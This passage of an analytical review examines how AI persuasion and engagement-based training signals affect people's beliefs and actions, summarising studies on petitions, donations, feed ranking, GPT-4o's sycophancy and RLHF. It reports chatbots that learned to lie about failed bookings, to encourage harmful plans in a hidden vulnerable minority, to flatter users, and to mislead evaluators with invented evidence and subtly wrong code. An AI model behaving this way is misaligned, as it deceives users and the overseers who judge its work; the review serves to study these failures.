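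People who like a petition more are presumably more likely to sign it, so this bias should have raised the correlations in the petition experiments and cannot easily explain why they were so low. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which covers how technology companies predict the lasting effects of product changes, describes a method that would settle the question. Researchers split each experiment at random, which gives them two estimates of the same effect with independent noise. The petition data are public, so researchers could estimate the effect on support from half of the people in each condition and the effect on signing from the other half.

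The comparison between the factual prompt and the other strategies is better evidence than either correlation, because people were randomly assigned to the groups. In the second experiment, about 1,000 people received the factual prompt and about 7,000 received another strategy. Signing rates differed by about 4 percentage points, with a standard error of at most 1.7. In the first experiment, the factual prompt had almost three times the effect on support but no advantage in signatures. Together, these results make it unlikely that a larger change in opinion reliably leads to a larger change in signing.

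An earlier review, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021), reached a different conclusion after comparing results from 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a persuasive message. The relative effectiveness of the messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the review as evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond, although its main conclusion is that they usually do. The findings may be compatible, because a pattern that holds across hundreds of studies can have exceptions. One likely exception is a prompt that does not argue for the cause but helps supporters plan when to sign.

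Information's weak effect is less surprising. Albarracin (2024) reviewed attempts to change behaviour and ranked them by how well they worked. Among those aimed at individuals, attempts to increase knowledge had the least effect, followed by attempts to change general attitudes and then beliefs. Attempts to change attitudes towards the behaviour itself did better, and attempts to change habits did best. Support for a petition is closer to a general attitude than to an attitude towards signing it today.

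### Raising money for Save the Children

Facts may change behaviour more when they are about the action itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. In this experiment, 2,888 people had a text conversation with a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6, or an AI system that discussed a neutral topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

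The researchers told the AI system to use a single strategy, giving concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. The AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. People who talked to the AI system were more likely to donate than those who talked to a canvasser, and those who donated gave more.

This result is consistent with the petition experiments, where the least effective prompt supplied facts about the issue. A person can learn a great deal about child poverty without learning whether her 50 pence would help. If the conversation convinces her that it would, it has changed a belief that bears directly on her decision. This is like raising the buyer's probability that the device works in the earlier example.

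But the experiment cannot show that this is why people gave. The AI system had only one strategy, while the canvassers used their own methods. In the paper's other experiments, AI systems also wrote far longer messages than people did and replied almost instantly. Participants rated their partners on seven possible reasons for giving, and the AI system scored higher on all of them. Its largest lead was in helping people make a plan to act, which was not the strategy it had been given. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that the ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. In the petition experiments, facts about the impact of signing also worked, but at least three other strategies worked better.

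About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI system nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. In three related experiments on political attitudes, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale after five to ten months but was still detectable.

The follow-up could easily have missed a lasting effect on donations. About 15% of the attitude effect remained. The same share of the donation effect would have been about 3 pence, and the margin of error on the original estimate was already almost 5 pence. The results therefore don't show that the change in attitudes outlasted the change in behaviour.

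The attitude experiments also show why a lasting change of mind does not establish that the persuasion was sound. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far attitudes moved very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely detect false claims, as the share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

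### Google DeepMind's evaluation

Google DeepMind has measured opinions and actions across a wider range of subjects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. It defines manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

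Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. They gave a starting answer on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and answered again. One group talked to a model instructed to push them towards a particular side using manipulative tactics. Another talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The control group turned over cards that also favoured one side.

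The control group in the petition experiments had heard no arguments, so the effects there include everything a persuasive conversation does. Akbulut and colleagues measured only what a conversation adds to the one-sided written arguments on the cards, and their figures should be smaller for that reason alone.

They counted a view as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale that the person already favoured. They counted it as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or the cards promoted. After the second answer, participants could take two actions, one of which cost them money. The table gives the percentage with each outcome, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix. The percentages for strengthened views exclude people who started on the opposing side, and those for flipped views include only those people.

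| Subject and outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: view flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
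| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: view flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On public policy, both versions of the model changed views more than the cards did, and both got more people to agree to sign a petition. The increase in donations was not statistically significant. The effects on views were largest in finance. More people also invested their bonus there, but the share who asked for an adviser was not significantly larger.

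In health, the model told to manipulate flipped more views than the cards did, but neither action changed significantly. The model with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening views. Akbulut and colleagues note that the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on other subjects, which might be a side effect of its safety training.

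The paper also reports large differences between countries, especially between India and the other two. For example, Indian participants were more likely to take the actions offered on policy and health, even though their views strengthened less often. These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who only read cards, so they show that people in some countries sign and donate more readily, but not that the model influenced them more.

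### What the evaluation counted as a belief

Akbulut and colleagues call their 0-to-100 answers beliefs, but none of them is a probability that a claim is true. On the policy question, people rated how far they supported a proposal, which is an attitude. On the health question, they rated their preference between supplements. One sleep tablet worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and had few side effects. A model could move someone's answer toward the faster tablet either by convincing her that grogginess is less common than she thought or by getting her to care less about it.

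In finance, participants expressed their belief by dividing an imaginary $1,000 or its equivalent between a steady fund and a risky one, aiming to make the most profit over five years. Someone who cared only about average profit would put everything into whichever fund she expected to grow more, even if the expected difference was slight. Putting 60% in the risky fund therefore reflects caution as well as belief. If someone moves from 60% to 85% after a conversation, she may have become more confident in the fund or more willing to take a risk. Asking for the probability that the risky fund will outperform the steady one would separate the two.

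Investing the bonus comes closer to betting on a belief, because participants thought they could lose money. In Britain they could keep an extra £1 or put some or all of it into their own plan. The full pound would become £2 if the plan grew by more than 5% and 50 pence if it fell by more than 5%. The possible gain is twice the possible loss, so a person who wants the highest average payment should invest whenever she thinks growth is more than half as likely as a fall. Someone who gives growth a 0.3 chance and a fall a 0.4 chance should invest, as should someone who is almost certain of growth, so the decision to invest shows only that a person's confidence in growth has passed a low threshold.

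A more serious flaw in the policy actions is that the petition always matched the participant's final view. Participants saw a petition for police facial recognition if they ended up in favour of it and a petition against it if they ended up opposed. One of the paper's tables describes the petition as aligned with the model's goal, but this was true only for participants who ended up on the model's side. In the petition experiments of Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, by contrast, a signature always supported the cause the model had argued for.

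A person's final view determines which petition they see, so the measures of belief and signing are not independent, and comparing them cannot show whether changing people's views changes what they do. For example, if a conversation converts 50 of 100 people opposed to a policy, and a set of cards converts 30 of another 100, the conversation has changed 20 more minds. But if 35 in every 100 people sign whatever petition agrees with them, both groups produce 35 signatures. The rise in signing that Akbulut and colleagues found therefore probably has a cause other than changed views, such as stronger opinions or more interest in the subject after a conversation.

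The same design weakens the most striking result in health, where participants changed their views but not their behaviour. Participants could pay for a short trial of the supplement they had chosen. Someone who switched from the fast sleep tablet to the gentle one could buy a trial of the gentle one, but she could have bought the fast one if she had not switched, so there is little reason to expect her change of mind to increase the number of trials. A much better test would offer everyone both supplements and record which one they bought.

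### Manipulative tactics and success

Akbulut and colleagues could also compare the methods of persuasion with their results, because some participants talked to a model told to manipulate them. They used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the responses from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the model given only a hidden goal.

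The first model gave more than three times as many manipulative responses but was no more successful on policy by any of the four measures. The instructions to manipulate did help on other subjects, strengthening more views in finance and both strengthening and flipping more views in health. But the researchers did not analyse cues for those subjects, so the difference might have come from some other change in how the model argued.

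People's views were less likely to change when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change when it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on the person's sources of information. None of the individual cues had a significant association with what people did. These associations don't show which tactics work, because the model may have turned to fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting.

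Mistakes in detecting the cues would also hide real associations. The language model that searched for them agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but matched human judgements on only 57% of a harder set. Still, errors probably do not account for the whole gap between 8.8% and 30.3%, since the model with more detected cues was the one instructed to use them. A developer who looked only at how many people changed their view on public policy would have rated that model about the same as the one told not to deceive anybody.

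## Clicks and thumbs-up in products with millions of users

Social media companies ranked posts by predicted clicks, likes and replies for years before AI companies began training chatbots on users' thumbs-up. These signals cost almost nothing to collect and come from millions of people. Researchers have compared the signals with what users say they want, and a few experiments have tested whether feeds and chatbots change users' opinions.

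### What Twitter's ranking amplified

A feed that ranks by *engagement* predicts how likely a user is to respond to each post and puts the highest-scoring posts first. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of response, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The ranking treats a response as a sign that the user wants to see the post. Economists call preferences inferred from actions *revealed preferences*, and those that people report *stated preferences*.

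*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's ranking selected for 806 American users with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order. They described the emotions in each tweet and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said how it affected their view of each political side.

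The recent tweets controlled for whom people had chosen to follow. Without them, a feed full of angry tweets might only reflect that the user followed angry people. Asking about each tweet separately allowed for more specific preferences, since someone may follow an account for its jokes but dislike its politics.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking, compared with the most recent tweets (standard deviations) |
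|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

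Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed. Yet users preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to the ones the ranking chose. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms select ranking systems that bring people back. Readers felt slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

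The effect on readers' views of the other side is less certain than the effect on content. Immediately after reading a tweet, participants rated how it had changed their view, so a demand effect could account for part of the change. The ratings also don't measure whether the change lasted until the next day.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that gave priority to the tweets people said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. Its effect on readers' views of the two sides did not differ significantly from that of the engagement ranking. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so a full-sized feed might have included more civil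 posts from political opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets sharply reduced hostile content without increasing the number of tweets from the reader's own side.

Asking people what they want to see does not measure what they believe, either. A reader may enjoy tweets she thinks are exaggerated, or believe a claim but prefer not to see it.

### Replies from people who disagree

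People sometimes respond to a post because they object to it. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 American X users said they held, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in their feeds, as labelled by a language model. Users' values correlated positively with those expressed by the accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with those the ranking promoted (−0.15). In a replication, the correlation with the values the ranking promoted was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans, so the mismatch is better established for Democrats.

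People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies did not. For Democrats, the correlation with stated values was 0.25 for likes, 0.41 for reposts and −0.07 for replies. For Republicans, it was 0.06 for replies, also well below the correlations for likes and reposts.

X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose one post has a 30% chance of a like and no chance of a reply, and another has a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. If a like counts as 1 and a reply as 27, the first post scores 0.30 and the second scores 0.05 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.59. The second post ranks higher even if every reply is a complaint, and the complaints lead the system to show more posts like it.

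Epstein and colleagues think such a loop could explain the mismatch, but they have not tested this. Their data on individual behaviour cover 961 responses from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of responses. If that share applies here, the finding about replies is based on about 65 replies.

Platforms could reduce the problem by asking users about individual posts. At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already ask questions such as "How interested are you in this post?", train a model to predict the answers, and include the predictions in their rankings. They also agreed that this can improve user retention. But users answer surveys far less often than they click, which makes the answers harder to predict, and engagement still dominates the rankings. Platforms that sell advertising also have a financial reason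 to keep people on the site longer.

### Whether the feed changes minds

More engagement does not show whether a feed has changed anyone's opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested for such changes in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it.

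Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an index of their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 41% of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed. Switching did not significantly change which party people identified with or their *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

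Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. A company that measured the algorithm's influence only by switching it off would therefore conclude that it had none. However, X made the algorithmic feed the default, so most people on the chronological feed had chosen to switch to it. They may differ from other users in how easily a feed influences them.

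*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) describes experiments in which people chose videos from different YouTube-style recommendations. The recommendations affected which videos people watched and for how long, but barely affected their political attitudes. The experiments did not cover long-term exposure or people who might be especially susceptible.

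In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Some people saw more posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and others saw fewer. This affected how they felt about the other party, and seeing more of these posts immediately made people sadder and angrier. According to Milli and colleagues, moving hostile posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared. A platform that measured only likes and shares would have missed the effect on polarization.

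### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Users press a chatbot's thumbs-up button to give an opinion, so it seems more informative than a click. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated what might happen if developers trained chatbots to win more thumbs-up. The researchers used language models to play the users and rate the replies. Over several rounds, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to produce more replies like those rated highly and fewer like those rated poorly.

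In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and it learned to encourage them because they rewarded it for doing so.

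These failures have different causes. The drug user approves because the chatbot told him what he wanted to hear, while the traveller approves because she believes she has a ticket. If the developers had asked her how likely it was that the booking had gone through and trained on her sincere answer, they would still have rewarded the lie.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A developer could easily miss this, because a random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of the vulnerable 2%. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to distinguish this chatbot from the original model.

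Attempts to prevent the problem sometimes made it harder to see. When the researchers mixed in ordinary safety training, the chatbot did better on safety tests but remained almost as harmful to the simulated therapy users. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

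The experiments had no human users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, so the results don't show how many real people would reward bad advice. They do show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group who do. Within six months, OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in a product that half a billion people used every week.

### The GPT-4o update

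On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon found it *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with them too readily. It also endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

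OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, released within days, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what had changed in training. OpenAI scores each response on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish tests of each change separately, so the thumbs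 signal probably contributed but has not been shown to be the only cause.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though most of their concern was about tone and style. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

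The trial with users was a poor check on this reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too, so the trial can agree with the reward even when both are wrong. The testers instead compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles.

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even when trial results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' judgement and to let some volunteers try new versions early. These changes add standards other than user approval. The plan to reward long-term satisfaction is less helpful, because people can stay satisfied with a product that doesn't work, as Listerine's customers did for decades.

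### Flattery that changes the user's mind

Flattery can change beliefs as well as ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied people who consulted an AI system about conflicts with others, including conflicts from their own lives. Compared with people who received less flattering answers, those who received flattering ones became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again.

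Here the flattering system got better ratings and also left users more certain, so a developer who rewarded certainty instead of ratings would still choose it. The developer would need evidence about the quarrel itself, such as the other person's account, which the AI system had not been given.

### The signals Meta tried

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's unusually detailed account of how it tried to use such signals. It describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, and the team measured both its breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much they used them if they used them at all).

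The team tried five signals:

- the user continued the conversation within ten minutes
- the user reacted with a "love" emoji
- the user reacted with a thumbs-up
- the user reacted with a thumbs-down
- the user wrote feedback about the response

For most of these signals, they trained a *classifier*, a model that takes the conversation and the latest response and estimates the probability that the user will take the corresponding action. Training penalises the classifier by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what the user did. If it assigned a probability of 0.8 to a thumbs-up, the penalty is −log 0.8, about 0.22, when the user gives one, and −log 0.2, about 1.61, when the user does not.

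This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the classifier scores best on average by giving its true estimate. But the classifier predicts only what the user will do, whatever the reason.

Nie and colleagues found in a small study that the classifiers for continuing and for thumbs-up agreed well with their main reward model, which they had trained on paid annotators' judgements of which response was more engaging. They still concluded that the classifiers were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

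Users often did not react to an early clarifying question but gave the final answer a thumbs-up, so the classifier favoured long answers over useful questions. Cursor's coding agent had the opposite problem because its reward let it safely avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. In both products, the reward for questions was wrong because it was based on something that happened at a different point in the conversation.

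Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the characters were saying things like "thank you" and "have a good night", so the classifier could learn that pleasantries cause approval. Nie and colleagues saw this as the same sycophancy problem that had affected ChatGPT.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests. If 90% of reactions were positive in role-play and 60% in image requests, a classifier could predict reactions fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation and outputting 0.9 or 0.6, without learning which responses are better. A chatbot trained on the classifier's scores could then get a higher reward for making an ordinary chat look more like role-play.

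Earlier turns also affected the signal. A user who was already pleased was more likely to react well to the next response, but the classifier gave too much weight to that earlier mood. It therefore rated the latest response too highly when the user had liked a previous one.

A failed release also made the team cautious. A reward model trained on conversations with users preferred their twelfth version to the previous one 70.7% of the time, but a reward model trained on internal conversations preferred it only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that they had optimised too far against the first reward model, past the point where its scores were reliable, and decided to keep such preference rates below 65% in future.

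They still used the classifiers for continuing and for thumbs-up, but only to help select training examples. The model writes several responses to a message, the scores help pick the best one, and the next version learns from it. This limits how far training can push the model toward higher scores, because the next version only imitates responses that an existing model wrote.

Correcting a reward model may not stop a chatbot's unwanted behavior. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

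The project met its own goal of increasing engagement, which is a measure of behaviour. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased it, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The team rejected thumbs-up as a direct reward because a chatbot could exploit the classifier's biases to earn high scores. The published results do not cover whether people believed what the characters told them or were better off for the conversation. The last version before the public launch scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the model it was based on. The team accepted some loss of this kind, which a user who came for company might not notice.

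### What users write back

Users also react to chatbots in words, and a reply like "that's wrong, the meeting is on Tuesday" is far more informative than a missing thumbs-up. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on people's replies to chatbots in a large public collection of conversations. When they had a language model sort 10,000 of these replies, about 82% expressed no clear verdict on the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

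They extracted about 186,000 usable reactions from a larger set, ranging from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The resulting reward model did about as well on standard tests as reward models trained on paid comparisons. It did especially well on tests of whether a reward model prefers correct answers to attractive ones, perhaps because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong.

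Users often objected when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request, and these unjustified complaints counted against the refusal. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, the share of test cases in which the reward model rightly ranked a refusal higher fell from 90% to 29%.

A written correction depends more on what the user believes than a thumbs-up does, because a user who tells the chatbot it is wrong has usually stopped believing the answer. But users who believe an error have no reason to correct it, so corrections can reveal only the errors that users notice.

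### Separating liking from reacting

Wang and colleagues correct for missing reactions by separating whether a user liked an answer from whether she was inclined to act on it, which gives four groups of answers. A user copies an answer only if she liked it and was inclined to act on it. An answer she didn't copy could belong to any of the other three groups, so the method estimates the probability of each.

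Suppose users see 100 factual answers and 100 friendly replies, and like 60 of each. They have an 80% chance of copying a factual answer they like, and a 10% chance of copying a friendly reply they like.

| | Factual answers | Friendly replies |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 60 | 60 |
| Liked and copied | 48 | 6 |
| Liked but not copied | 12 | 54 |
| Not copied, whether liked or not | 52 | 94 |
| Chance that the user liked an uncopied one | 12/52 = 0.23 | 54/94 = 0.57 |

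A company that treated every uncopied answer as a failure would conclude that users liked 48% of the factual answers and 6% of the friendly replies. If it trained a chatbot on these figures, the chatbot would learn to avoid friendly conversation. The correction counts each uncopied factual answer as 0.23 of a liked one and each uncopied friendly reply as 0.57. The corrected percentages are 48 + 52 × 0.23 and 6 + 94 × 0.57, both about 60%.

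For this to work, the company must know the 0.8 and the 0.1, which it cannot work out from the copies alone. A copying rate of 48% could mean that users like 60% of the answers and copy 80% of those, or that they like 80% and copy 60% of those. A seller who sees only what a buyer will pay faces the same problem. Wang and colleagues prove that their method gives an unbiased result if its estimates of the four groups are correct, but getting those estimates right is much of the difficulty. The company could check them by asking a random sample of users, including some who had not copied the answer, whether they liked it.

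The method did well in tests with simulated copying. The researchers took three collections of answers with known ratings, hid most of the ratings as if users had not reacted, and tried to recover them. The method explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% when they treated every missing reaction as dislike. But the simulation assumed, as the method does, that people react only to answers they like. Real users sometimes copy an answer by mistake or to show a friend how bad it is, and some replies on X express dislike.

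Even a perfect correction recovers only what users liked. Suppose that 15 of the 60 factual answers they liked were wrong, and that users liked those 15 because they believed them. The corrected figure is still 60, although only 45 of the answers were right. If the chatbot then learns to state its errors more confidently, and users believe and like ten more wrong answers, the figure rises to 70 but still includes only 45 right answers. The company would record this as an improvement unless someone checked the answers.

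## Human evaluators who approve wrong answers

In 2024 researchers trained small language models with RLHF and found that human evaluators then approved more of the models' wrong answers. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and had nobody to please, so they probably believed most of the wrong answers they approved were right. A training signal that measured their beliefs perfectly would still have rewarded wrong answers.

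### Two tasks with known answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The researchers knew which outputs were right because several people working without a time limit had agreed on the answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem had an average of 34 tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests.

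For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions and a more general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

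People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which, on 250 questions for each task. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. They could consult the passage, but reading it in full would have taken about 15 minutes. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Everyone rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

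The researchers reported how often outputs were correct, how often evaluators approved them, how often evaluators misjudged them in either direction, and how often evaluators approved a wrong output (a false positive). They calculated false positives only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
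|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Barely changed | Barely changed | Barely changed |
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluation errors, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positives, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In programming, approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, readers ended up less accurate than chance. Their errors rose much more than their approvals, so they were also rejecting more right answers.

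Carelessness does not explain these results, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for most evaluators, including more than 70% of the readers and nine of the ten programmers.

The confidence ratings are a poor measure of how strongly people believed what they approved. A correct verdict on a program earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%. A wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" earned $2. Someone who gives a program a 0.6 chance of being correct expects 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = $5.80 from claiming certainty, but only $3.20 from choosing 75%. Claiming certainty always pays more on average, so this is not a proper scoring rule. Even so, most of the additional wrong approvals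 of programs were at 75%, which suggests that many evaluators reported real doubt or preferred a safer payment.

### How wrong answers became convincing

Before training, the reading model often invented nonsensical or irrelevant evidence, and sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, it still invented evidence, but its arguments were consistent and their mistakes about cause and effect were harder to spot. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason for agreeing. It also quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

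Wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before training, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, which the model had never seen. The wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on testing. They contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

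*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes the same problem with references. Someone has to check the references to tell whether an answer is sourced or only looks sourced, and training on people's preferences skips this laborious step.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs without relying on evaluators, using a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the model trained with RLHF, it did little better than chance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* treats such a result as the probe failing to transfer from one task to another. The model may still represent the difference between correct and wrong programs in a form the probe did not detect.

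### A flaw in the reading experiment

The reading experiment had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the version with the general reward and found that the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The original code had cut each story to about a tenth of the average story length before passing it to the model. GPT-4o judged that nearly nine in ten of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story. In most cases, the model could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

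Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and changed the prompts to say that a checker would mark which quotations really came from the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

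In a reply included in the forum version of the critique, the original researchers said that the flaws in the reward were intentional. They said they wanted to imitate evaluators who lack time to check a long article, and that they never rewarded deception directly. Many evaluators do work under those conditions. But evaluators' lack of time does not explain why the model itself should lack the story, and the original paper presented its training as standard RLHF.

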